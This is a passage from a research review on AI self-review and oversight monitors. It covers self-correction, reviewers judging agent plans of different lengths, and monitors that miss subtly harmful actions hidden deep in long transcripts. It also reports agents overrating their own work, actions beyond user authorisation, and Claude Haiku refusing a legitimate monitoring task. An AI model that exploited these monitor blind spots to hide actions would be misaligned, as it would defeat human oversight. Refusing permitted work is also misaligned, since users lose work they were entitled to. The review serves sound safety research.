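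Tsui attributes the difference to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while in two of the three reasoning datasets examined it contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B without reasoning from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% for the same model in reasoning mode. Without reasoning, the model could therefore correct most of these errors, but usually did so only when "Wait" was added.

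Every item contained an error, so these scores can't show whether "Wait" helps the model tell wrong answers from right ones or just makes it more likely to doubt itself. Moving the error from the model's own answer to a user's message also changes both who appears to have made it and whether the model has to respond, since a model can stop after stating its own answer but must reply to a user. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects.

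The benefit is also much smaller for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own output and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to recognise many of the rest in any context, in which case a fresh session with the same model wouldn't help.

### Rating one's own actions

A model may also stick to an answer because its input shows that the answer was its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B geography questions and then let it reconsider. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Sticking to an answer is not always a mistake, so this doesn't show that the model became worse at recognising errors.

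Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, directly measured how well models distinguish working patches from failing ones. Models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely each was to be correct, and the software's tests determined which patches worked. The AUC was 0.99 when a user presented the patch in a new context, 0.92 when the rating was a follow-up question in the same conversation, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. A shift in the models' threshold for calling a patch correct can't explain this drop, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. The models raised their ratings more for failing patches than for working ones.

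When a model rated another model's patches in the same two formats, the AUC stayed at 0.99, which rules out length and format as the cause. Telling a model in a new context that it had written the patch made little difference to its ratings. The bias also appeared when the model could no longer see the reasoning behind its action, so the bias doesn't require an explicit argument for the action.

Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias. This seems to conflict with Tsui's results for reasoning models, but Tsui planted the errors, while Khullar and colleagues found the bias mainly when models rated work they had produced themselves. Planted errors may therefore make reasoning models look better at checking their own work than they are. However, Khullar and colleagues' interactions were short, so the size of the effect in a long agent session is unknown. The AUC of 0.99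 also suggests that the failing patches were easy to recognise.

### Earlier mistakes and later steps

An uncorrected mistake can also make later steps worse. Even if each step were independent and 99% accurate, a model would have only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the error rate itself rises as a task goes on. The models they tested kept a running total by looking up a number in a supplied dictionary and adding it at each turn.

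To separate the effect of length from that of past mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any decline must come from length. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues the pattern of errors in its history.

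Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by errors in their earlier answers, even when every one was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to reasoning models on simple, repetitive tasks. But a model reviewing its own work has to read what it wrote, so the Qwen3 finding may not apply to review.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues tested that case in *Contextual Drag* (2026). They gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing their own solution. The wrong solutions came from the three best open models on each task, so most models were reading another model's mistake. The table shows average accuracy on selected problems from four mathematics competitions.

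| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

Correct solutions generally helped, so the extra length can't be the main cause of the harm. Wrong solutions lowered accuracy even when the model hadn't written them, although the two strongest models lost very little. Accuracy usually fell even when the model was told that the solution was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than usual even when it had itself correctly rejected the solution. On an arithmetic puzzle, solutions written after seeing a wrong one resembled it in structure more than solutions written from scratch did. A model can therefore notice an error and still be influenced by it.

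*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work. On one such task, a set of visual puzzles, they still recovered in only 23% of cases, and on a logic test ordinary models recovered more often. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that accuracy depended mainly on the first candidate answer, and that models reflected more on easier problems than on hard ones.

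### What a fresh session gives up

A fresh reviewer doesn't know why the model made its choices. For example, if a manager approved a refund in an earlier message that the reviewer can't see, the reviewer may flag the refund even though it is valid.

Song's experiments probably understate this drawback, because a reviewer can find many of the planted errors from the work alone. When the errors concerned whether the work suited its intended setting, reviewers caught 18% in the same session and 13% in a fresh one. Song did not test this difference. In the follow-up, withholding the requirements raised F1 by 2 to 3 points for two Gemini reviewers and left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged. These differences are also untested.

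Background matters more in some real code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that review agents performed up to 25.5% worse on a company's internal repositories than on public ones. The researchers attribute part of the drop to bugs that require domain knowledge or more of the surrounding code to find. They did not compare fresh and same-session reviewers.

Deleting a model's earlier replies can also remove useful work. Across all 2,973 conversations that Li and colleagues replayed, deleting them raised scores by an average of only 2.7 points. Scores fell by 13 points on coding tasks and by 15 points for DeepSeek V3.2.

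Short summaries of a model's earlier replies may keep much of the benefit of both including those replies in full and removing them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each earlier reply in real conversations with one sentence, which often worked as well as keeping the full text. Deleting the whole history clearly lowered quality. In one conversation, a model asked to switch data-plotting methods carried over a setting that was wrong for the new method. It wrote correct code when the earlier reply was removed.

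According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's engineers found that agents often overrate their own results, especially on subjective tasks such as design, and similarly assigned the judging to a separate agent. In a post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic describes using structured documents to pass context between sessions. For the refund, such a document could include the policy and the approval record but leave out the agent's argument for paying. The reviewer should get the approval record from the shop's own system, because if the agent mistook something for a manager's approval, its summary could repeat the mistake.

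## How many planned steps a reviewer should read at once

A separate reviewer is most useful if it can stop a mistake before it takes effect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says a reviewer can check a whole plan before any of it runs, check each action (or the next few) just before it runs, or check the record afterwards, when it is too late to prevent harm. Reviewing in advance requires choosing a unit of review, which is the number of steps the reviewer judges in one call.

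Suppose the support agent plans to look up the order, look up the manager's approval, and pay the $180 refund. Reviewing all three steps in one call costs less than reviewing them in three, and the reviewer can see how the steps fit together. But neither lookup has run yet, so the reviewer can't check whether an approval exists. A reviewer that reads only the payment step, after both lookups have run, can check their results.

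Records of real agent runs, such as the 1,000 in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), can't show how many steps a reviewer should read at once, because long runs also contain different errors from short ones. Han and colleagues therefore built plans in which only the number of steps reviewed at once changes.

### One wrong step at the end of a correct plan

The researchers started with correct plans from two settings: a retail customer-service agent and AppWorld, where an agent works across several apps. In each plan, they replaced one write (a step that changes data) with a wrong one. The wrong write used real order, product and customer numbers, and the researchers ran it on a copy of the database to make sure the system would accept it.

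In half of the errors, the altered plan got one detail of a requested action wrong. A customer might ask to exchange a blue lamp for a green one, but the plan orders a white one that is also in stock. In another 30%, the plan did something nobody had asked for, such as changing an address. The remaining 20% affected the wrong person's data, for example by cancelling another customer's order.

The clean twin is the same plan with the correct write. Each reviewer judged both twins as plans of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 steps, in a separate call each time. The write that differs between the twins always came last. In the one-step version, everything before that write had already run, and the reviewer saw the results. In the eight-step version, the reviewer saw the seven earlier steps only as plans, without their results.

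The instructions discouraged needless rejections. They told the reviewer that other software had already checked formats and permissions, that a lookup isn't faulty just because its result is still missing, and that every rejection must name a specific fault.

The table shows the retail results for Llama-3.3-70B, the main reviewer, and the J (catch rate minus false alarm rate) of two stronger models.

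| Steps per call | Llama: catch rate | Llama: false alarm rate | Llama: J | Claude Opus 4.8: J | GPT-5.6 Sol: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 | 0.953 | 0.858 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 | 0.806 | 0.710 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 | 0.677 | 0.442 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 | 0.258 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Llama's catch rate was highest when it read eight steps at a time, but it also rejected 29 of the 31 correct plans at that length, so the catch rate alone is not enough to decide how many steps it should read. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected one correct plan when it read single steps and all 31 when it read eight at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol went from rejecting three to rejecting all 31.

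There were only 31 correct plans, so each one changes the false alarm rate by about 3 points, and small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The collapse at eight steps is much too large to be chance. The decline was milder on AppWorld, which had 200 correct plans. Between one step and eight, J fell from 0.66 to 0.29 for Claude, from 0.47 to 0.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.50 to 0.19 for Llama. All six reviewers in the study had their highest J at one or two steps in both settings.

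It is less clear whether two steps are ever better than one. In retail, two steps were best for Llama and for the smallest reviewer, Qwen2.5-14B. When Llama read a single step, it often reported faults that weren't there. For example, it rejected an exchange in which the requested and proposed items were identical. Han and colleagues think a second step gives it some grounding. But adding meaningless filler to the one-step prompt lowered Llama's false alarm rate from 42% to 23%, nearly as much as the second step did. Llama's better results with two steps may therefore have little to do with what the second step contains.

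Reasoning before the verdict helped only with short plans. In a separate test of Qwen3-32B, reasoning raised J from 0.52 to 0.73 at one step in retail, but J was about 0.03 at eight steps with or without it.

### Discrimination fell in one setting, the threshold moved in the other

When catches and false alarms rise together, the reviewer may simply have become quicker to reject. To check this, the researchers asked each reviewer for the probability of an error, from 0 to 100, and calculated the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

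| Reviewer | Retail AUC, 2 → 8 steps | AppWorld AUC, 2 → 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 → 0.61 | 0.69 → 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.99 → 0.79 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.97 → 0.66 | 0.78 → 0.75 |

In retail, all six reviewers became worse at ranking wrong plans above correct ones. Even with the best possible threshold, Llama's J would fall from 0.60 at two steps to 0.21 at eight. In AppWorld, only Qwen2.5-14B's ranking clearly changed between two and eight steps. The other reviewers' results are consistent with a threshold shift. Resetting Claude's threshold in AppWorld gave it a J of 0.59 at eight steps, not clearly below its 0.67 at one step.

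The same repair worked less well for GPT-5.6 Sol in AppWorld, where the model reached 0.36 at eight steps and 0.65 at one. Most of its loss in ranking ability came with the increase from one step to two, when its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.78, so a comparison that starts at two steps misses this drop.

The two settings probably differ because a longer plan hides more output in retail. Every retail step returned something, typically about 600 characters. In AppWorld, 44% of the steps returned nothing, and the median result was 40 characters. Han and colleagues say this explanation fits their results but is not proven, since the settings also differ in other ways.

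### Steps that have no results yet

To test the effect of missing results directly, the researchers ran the correct plans, recorded what each step returned, and showed Llama these results for every step except the final write. In a separate test, they added filler instead of the results. The table shows Llama's performance at eight steps.

| Eight-step plans | Catch rate | False alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
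| Retail, no results | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 |
| Retail, filler added | 100% | 96.8% | 0.032 |
| Retail, real results added | 78.0% | 29.0% | 0.490 |
| AppWorld, no results | 100% | 81.5% | 0.185 |
| AppWorld, real results added | 97.4% | 62.5% | 0.349 |

When Llama could see the results, its false alarms in retail no longer rose with the number of steps. Its catch rate dropped by 19 points, because many of its earlier catches had come from rejecting almost everything. In AppWorld, showing the results removed only 38% of the rise in false alarms, and the study doesn't explain the rest.

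Longer prompts can't have caused the retail collapse, because the prompts in this experiment got shorter as the plans grew. Turning an executed step back into a planned one removes its result, so the median retail prompt fell from 4,927 tokens at one planned step to 3,264 at eight. Adding filler to make up the difference didn't help. Llama did worse because it no longer had the information in the results, which is a different problem from the dilution that lowers catch rates in padded documents.

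Lost information is not quite the whole explanation. Llama rejected 11 of the 12 correct eight-step retail plans in which the reviewer could trace every identifier, such as an order number, in the preceding steps without the missing results. Training also made a large difference. On eight-step plans for new tasks, without any results, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on labelled plans of all five lengths reached a J of 0.625, while a version trained only on one-step and two-step plans reached 0.040.

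The eight-step plans therefore held enough information to tell most twins apart, unless the trained model had learned some quirk of the planted errors, which came from the same procedure in training and testing. Missing results seem to do harm partly by leading untrained reviewers to reject plans they could have judged.

The reviewers' reasons fit this explanation. In 73% of its false alarms on the longer retail plans, Qwen2.5-14B required a result that was not yet available. Llama rejected one correct five-step plan because an order "has not been observed yet", although its instructions ruled out that objection. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only the outcome of an agent's work raised false alarms on 33% of correct runs, despite being instructed not to fault steps merely because it couldn't verify them.

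Letting the reviewer abstain did not solve the problem. When Llama could defer a decision, it deferred 61% of the correct eight-step retail plans and 38% of the wrong ones. On the plans it did decide, its J was 0.18, compared with 0.62 at two steps.

Filling in the missing results with another model's predictions helped only with medium-length plans. At five steps, predicted results raised J from 0.11 to 0.30, while real results raised it to 0.45. At eight steps, J was 0.08 with either the predictions or meaningless text in the same places. The predictions became less accurate with each step further ahead.

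### Errors earlier in the plan

In the main results, every error was in the last step, but a real plan can go wrong anywhere. When the researchers moved the error to the fourth of eight steps in retail, Qwen2.5-14B's catch rate fell from 100% to 23.7%. Llama's fell from 97% to 88%, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 100% to 70%.

Qwen2.5-14B missed these errors even though it rejected every correct eight-step plan. In this study, all the steps before the first one a reviewer flags count as approved. The model presumably flagged a step near the end, so the wrong fourth step counted as approved.

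Asking for a separate verdict on each step within a single call reduces this weakness. The agent can then carry out the steps before the first rejection and plan again from there. By the researchers' calculation, Llama would let an average of 4.2 steps of a correct eight-step plan go ahead. It would let through 1.5% of wrong final writes, compared with 17% when it read two steps at a time. It would let through none of the 60 errors in the fourth position. However, it still objected to at least one step in 94% of the correct plans, and the study didn't run the replanning that would follow.

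The best argument for reading more steps at once is that some errors show only across several steps. Han and colleagues tried to test this with 100 two-part errors in which the first part was harmless alone. But the second part was always wrong on its own, and Llama caught all 100 errors however many steps it read at once. The experiment can't show whether a reviewer who reads only a few steps at once misses errors that exist only in combination. The study also stops at eight steps, and its reviewers read plans, so they had less evidence than a monitor that reads a long transcript after the run and sees the result of every step.

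### What a longer unit saves

Each call to a reviewer has a fixed cost F, for the instructions, the customer's request and the list of tools, and a cost i for each step it reads. A call that covers L steps therefore costs

C(L) = F + L × i

From live runs, the researchers estimated that each call uses a fixed 655 tokens or so (F), plus about 135 for each step (i). A two-step call then uses 925 tokens, or about 463 per step, and an eight-step call uses 1,735 tokens, or about 217 per step.

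Reading eight steps at a time uses about 246 fewer tokens per step but lowers Llama's J in retail by 0.567, or about 433 tokens saved per full point of J. It would make sense only if a full point, the difference between guessing and perfect discrimination, were worth less than 433 tokens per step.

False alarms can also cancel out the tokens saved by reviewing more steps per call. If any rejection ends the task, the researchers estimate that Llama would use about 5,200 review tokens per completed eight-step retail task when it reads two steps per call, and about 26,900 when it reads all eight, because so few correct plans would pass review.

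This estimate depends heavily on what the plans contain. When Llama reviewed correct plans that an agent had drafted itself, its false alarm rate at eight steps was 28% instead of 94%. With these plans, the eight-step unit used fewer tokens per completed task, about 2,400 compared with 5,400.

But the agent's drafts were almost entirely lookups, and only about 0.5% of the eight-step drafts ended in a write. When the researchers added the original writes to the end of drafted lookups, the false alarm rate at eight steps was 92%, though only 13 pairs of plans were usable at that length. Reviewing many steps at once may work for a series of lookups but be a poor choice for a plan that ends in a write such as a refund.

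### Running the lookups first

A lookup changes nothing, so an agent can usually run it without approval and give the reviewer a real result. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. A small model works through the task and runs its lookups immediately, but pauses before the first step that would change something. A larger model then reads up to six steps, including the lookup results, and either approves them or corrects the first one it rejects.

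On the retail benchmark that supplied the plans in the twin study, this system completed 87.7% of tasks, compared with 88.6% for the large model alone and 80.4% for the small one alone. It reduced calls to the large model from 13.1 to 3.1 per task. When the large model also reviewed the lookups, its calls more than tripled and the success rate fell. These results suggest that a reviewer can handle six steps at once when it can see their results, but Wang and colleagues measured completed tasks and had no matched correct plans, so the reviewer's J is unknown.

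Claude Code reviews one action at a time, counting several chained commands as one action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that checks risky actions before they run, while read-only tools and most edits inside the project run without review. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The two rates come from different kinds of action, so combining them would not give a fair J.

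This reviewer never sees tool results, which keeps malicious instructions in a file or web page from reaching it. Anthropic found that it did worse on the unauthorised actions when it also saw the results and the agent's messages. This doesn't necessarily contradict the retail experiment, because the test added both kinds of text together, and the messages rather than the results may have made the reviewer worse. The tasks also differ, since authorisation for a deletion depends mostly on what the user wrote, while the correctness of an exchange depends on what the order contains. A drawback of hiding tool results is that if the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

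Short units have a different drawback when the reviewer is a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Nobody knows how many of those plans and actions deserved rejection, so these figures don't show that people judge plans better than single actions.

A controlled test with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

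## Monitors that read long agent transcripts

A monitor that reads a finished transcript doesn't face the missing results that led Han and colleagues' reviewers to reject correct plans, but length is a bigger problem. Martin and Roger point out in *Classifier Context Rot* that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000.

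### Misses after 800,000 tokens of ordinary work

Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three leading models of early 2026, as monitors. Each model read a transcript and answered yes or no to whether the agent had done anything harmful. In the main test, the transcript contained a subtly harmful action, and the monitor read that transcript either by itself or after 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work from other sessions. The models missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often when the harmless work came first.

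These ratios show how badly a test on short transcripts can overstate a monitor's performance on long ones, but they don't show which monitor is best. Since no monitor can miss more than 100% of the actions, a thirtyfold rise is possible only for one that originally missed at most 3.3%. A monitor that originally missed half of them could at most double its misses. The monitor with the largest increase may therefore still have caught the most actions.

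The researchers also put a single, plainly harmful action into real coding transcripts. All three models were much worse at spotting it in long transcripts than in short ones, and none caught every such action in the long ones.

This helps answer whether recent models that cope well with padding can also spot problems in long inputs, which the padding experiments left open. GPT-5.4 lost only a few points on heavily padded visual puzzles, but as a monitor it missed at least twice as many harmful actions after 800,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the two tests start from different lengths, but it suggests that how well a model answers a specific question in a long input is a poor guide to how well it finds something wrong there.

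The main test also put the harmful part at the very end, where it is easier to catch. When the researchers placed 500,000 tokens of harmless work before it and 100,000 after it, the catch rate fell to 5% for a monitor that didn't reason first. It fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. Similarly, when the researchers moved the obvious action through the transcript, it was hardest to catch in the middle, and the effect was stronger without reasoning.

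More reasoning usually raised the catch rate. However, GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when the subtle actions came at the end, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget it was given. Part of the benefit may come from the answer format. The reply had to begin with the verdict, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to decide before it wrote any analysis.

It is unclear how much of the loss comes from a threshold shift, because the researchers adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts but did not measure the false alarm rate precisely. Even within that limit, a threshold shift could cause many misses. Suppose a monitor catches 97% of harmful transcripts and flags just under 2% of clean ones. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a stricter threshold that cut false alarms to 0.1% would also cut the catch rate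 to about 80%, raising misses from 3% to 20% without any change in how well the monitor ranks the transcripts. Both false alarm rates are below 2%, and it would take hundreds of clean transcripts to tell them apart reliably.

A threshold shift can't explain the effect of position in the same way. Moving the obvious action within a transcript leaves the clean version unchanged, so the false alarm rate is the same for every position. Any drop in the catch rate when the action moves from the end to the middle is therefore an equal drop in J, and a real loss in the monitor's ability to detect the action.

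Detection in real sessions could differ for two reasons. First, the researchers built the long transcripts by joining separate sessions. A real long session usually stays on one project, so its ordinary steps may look more like the harmful one. Second, each harmful action took up only a short stretch of text. Evidence spread over a whole session could be harder to put together, but the researchers did not test this.

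The three models are also no longer the newest, and the effect may be larger or smaller in their successors. Simple changes, including reminders within the transcript and repeated checks during the run, recovered some of the losses in the same models. Fine-tuning an older model, GPT-4.1, helped mainly on tests that closely resembled its training examples.

### Clean transcripts that look suspicious

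A smaller study found the opposite symptom. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, gave seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, transcripts of an agent that reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. The monitor rated each transcript from 1 (no suspicious activity) to 5 (extremely suspicious). The transcripts ranged from under 10,000 tokens to more than 50,000, and each one with a violation had a clean twin. The main measure was

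suspicion gap = mean score of transcripts with a violation − mean score of clean transcripts

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to almost nothing above 50,000 tokens. In transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, monitors could give clean versions higher scores than versions with a violation. Yang and colleagues call this paranoia because the monitors treated harmless activity as suspicious.

They prefer the gap to the AUC because, they say, it responds to a general rise in suspicion. But adding a point to every score would leave both measures unchanged, as long as no score hit the top of the scale. A gap close to zero means the clean scores rose to nearly the level of the others, which is a loss of discrimination and not just a shift in the threshold.

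The collapse also occurred for only two of the four kinds of violation. The gap fell sharply when the monitor had to check a recipient or add up several payments. When it had to match a role to a person or apply a restriction that the user had set, the gap was small at every length, so length can't be the main reason that the monitor did badly on those violations.

The sample is small, with 20 transcripts for each combination of length and position. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two means of 20 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.6 points, or somewhat less if the scores of twins are positively correlated. Small gaps, especially small reversals, could be due to chance.

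The way the transcripts were lengthened raises a bigger doubt, because the added material consisted of email and file searches, and its share of the transcript did not grow smoothly.

| What the monitor had to do | Added share, 20,000–30,000 tokens | 30,000–40,000 tokens | Over 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a recipient | 10% | 47% | 58% |
| Match a role to a person | 2% | 47% | 53% |
| Add up several payments | 8% | 9% | 6% |
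| Apply a restriction | 36% | 48% | 53% |

For the first kind of violation, the added share rises from 10% to 47% at 30,000 tokens, the length beyond which the researchers report trouble. The longer transcripts of this kind contain more text and also far more activity unrelated to paying friends. For the third kind, added searches make up only 6% of the longest transcripts. Most of their length must come from elsewhere, presumably from longer original runs, so the long and short versions are probably not the same item with and without padding.

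Activity unrelated to the task matters because the monitor's scorecard lists "information gathering that serves no apparent purpose for the main task" as a sign of high suspicion, worth a score of 4. A clean transcript full of unrelated searches fits that description well. However, under the same instructions, it is never suspicious for the agent to access information available to it, so the monitor had conflicting guidance. Yang and colleagues attribute the paranoia to cognitive overload, meaning that the model can no longer keep track of events and defaults to suspicion. But a model that kept track perfectly and followed the scorecard literally might also have given those clean transcripts a high score.

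Some monitors gave no usable verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess the third kind of violation in every transcript up to 40,000 tokens and in 80% to 87% of the longer ones, apparently because it interpreted the task as a request for help with financial crime. Length didn't cause these refusals, since they were more common in the shorter transcripts.

### Why one study finds misses and the other false alarms

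The two studies differ in nearly everything except the basic question.

| | *Classifier Context Rot* | *Paranoid Monitors* |
|---|---|---|
| Longest transcripts | Over 800,000 tokens | Over 50,000 tokens |
| Added text | Ordinary coding work | Email and file searches |
| Guidance on what to flag | Categories of harm, plus legitimate activities to leave alone | A long list of warning signs |
| Verdict | Yes or no, with false alarms below 2% | Score from 1 to 5, with no threshold |
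| Main result | More misses | Clean transcripts look suspicious |

The results differ partly because the researchers scored the monitors differently. Martin and Roger tuned each monitor to flag almost no clean transcripts, so if a monitor got worse at telling clean transcripts from problematic ones, this would mainly show up as misses. Yang and colleagues set no threshold, so any rise in the scores of clean transcripts counted directly against the monitor.

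The kind of evidence probably matters too. A dangerous command in a coding session is suspicious in itself, and if the monitor overlooks it, the rest of the transcript looks fine. But the monitor can clear a payment only by finding the message that authorised it, so if it overlooks that message among thousands of lines, a correct payment looks unauthorised. In the refund example, a monitor that overlooks the $180 refund misses a breach, while one that sees the refund but overlooks the manager's approval raises a false alarm.

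On this reading, both studies could be measuring the same thing. When a monitor doesn't pick up the evidence that would settle a case, it gives a default verdict, which depends on the prompt, the surrounding text and the model's training. Defaults vary between models. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked models to judge sessions that contained no evidence either way and allowed them to answer that they couldn't verify, which they did only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the bad sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean ones.

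That doesn't prove the long-transcript monitors were falling back on defaults, since their transcripts did contain the evidence. It would be fairly easy to test this by running both sets of instructions on the same transcripts, with graded scores and clean twins. If the default explanation is right, changing the instructions should turn many of the misses into false alarms while J stays low.

### When length makes no difference

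In Xu's main experiment, several customers share an AI service, and the monitor has to decide whether the assistant gave a customer someone else's data. In each session, a user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant supplies one. Xu drew two plausible values at random and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the user, so that a session with a leak looks exactly like one without.

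No monitor can do better than chance on such sessions, and Xu gives a formula for how well a monitor can do in general. The formula uses the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if clean and bad transcripts look exactly alike and 1 if no transcript could be either. In Xu's version, balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½TV. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so this is the same as

J ≤ TV

J can't exceed TV because J is the probability that a monitor flags a bad transcript minus the probability that it flags a clean one, and TV is the largest such difference that any set of flagged transcripts can produce. A stronger model can't get past this limit, which depends only on what the transcripts contain. If the shop's managers approve refunds by phone and nobody records the calls, the transcripts of approved and unapproved refunds are identical, so a monitor's J is 0 however short they are.

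Xu tested the effect of length with agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, placing the personal detail in the middle and unrelated tool calls around it. Average balanced accuracy over seven models stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. The models were already at about chance in the shortest sessions, so their accuracy had no room to fall as sessions got longer.

Length began to matter when the monitor had two runs to compare. In this condition, it also received a second run of the same request, carried out with different data from the other customer, and a rule telling it to block the session if the two answers differed. Five of the seven models did about as well on 64 turns as on 2, or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen2.5-72B, went from almost perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones, losing up to 39 points (0.78 in J).

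The monitors that collapsed in long sessions showed no sign of it in their short-session scores. The average over all seven models declined smoothly with length, but no model behaved like the average. Someone choosing a monitor would therefore have to test that model on sessions as long as the ones it will monitor. All of these models are fairly old, the sessions were artificial, and 64 turns is short for an agent, so the share of monitors that collapse could be quite different today.

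Xu also shows that monitors can do badly on short inputs. In one version, every leaked value was of the wrong kind, as when a user asks for a delivery address and gets a blood type. A 20-line program that checks each value against a list caught every case without false alarms. Nine models, reading sessions of only two lines, averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy, or a J of about 0.22. Telling seven of them to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. A low score on long transcripts is therefore not enough to show that length caused the errors.

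### Ordinary failures in agent logs

Most problems in agent sessions aren't harmful in the sense of these tests. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes several ordinary problems from research work that a monitor has to notice. In one case, the training data included material derived from the validation data, so an apparent improvement was not real. In another, a check of a connection to an outside service passed only because the software reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. Every line in such a record may look fine on its own, so the monitor has to connect the encouraging result with where the data or the response came from. These are selected cases in which a specially designed monitor traced the problem, so they don't show how often monitors catch such problems.

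*Catching One in Five* reports how often a judge's findings reached the people who needed them in a real product, the food-ordering agent described at the start. In one batch of conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic system had captured two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects, but the release gate had not stopped any of the conversations.

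Length appears to explain little of this. The conversations had only five to nine user turns, and Zhang and colleagues never varied the length. The gate never read the judge's output, and the judge's scoring form was a further obstacle. It had headings for the user's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, but none for mistakes with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. Of 114 notes about such mistakes, 113 ended up under tone of voice. Half of the 30 recurring problems the reviewers found were of types that had no heading on the form.

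Zhang and colleagues describe a pattern that resembles an effect of distance. The system sometimes captured defects visible in one turn, such as a reply in the wrong language, but hardly any that required reading the whole conversation, such as an order confirmation that refers to a proposal from three turns earlier. However, they rate how well it captured each type only in words, from "medium" to almost none, and the ratings reflect what the system recorded under its headings, not the judge's free-text notes. Those notes mention confirmation problems 105 times, so the judge did not miss all events that span several turns.

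But many of those notes may have been wrong. As a check on the human reviews, two people independently labelled 80 conversations and between them found a defect in 16 (20%). The judge noted problems in 57%. If the two sets of conversations are comparable, even a judge that caught every defective conversation must also have noted problems in at least 46% of the sound ones, so its J was at most 0.54. The two people may also have missed some defects, in which case the judge's J could have been higher. Still, a gate that acted on these notes would probably have stopped many good conversations.

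Two datasets from 2025 test whether models can find where an agent's work went wrong. Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Models had to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

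The researchers compared giving the model the whole log at once with giving it one step at a time and asking after each step whether the mistake had occurred. Reading the whole log worked better for identifying the agent responsible, and going step by step worked better for identifying the step where the mistake occurred. It makes sense that blame is easier to assign after reading the whole log, while a separate question about each step makes the model examine it. But step-by-step reading stops at the first step the model flags, so the risk of a false alarm ending the search early grows with each step. If the model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the mistake is at step 30, it has only a 23% chance (0.95^29) of reaching it.

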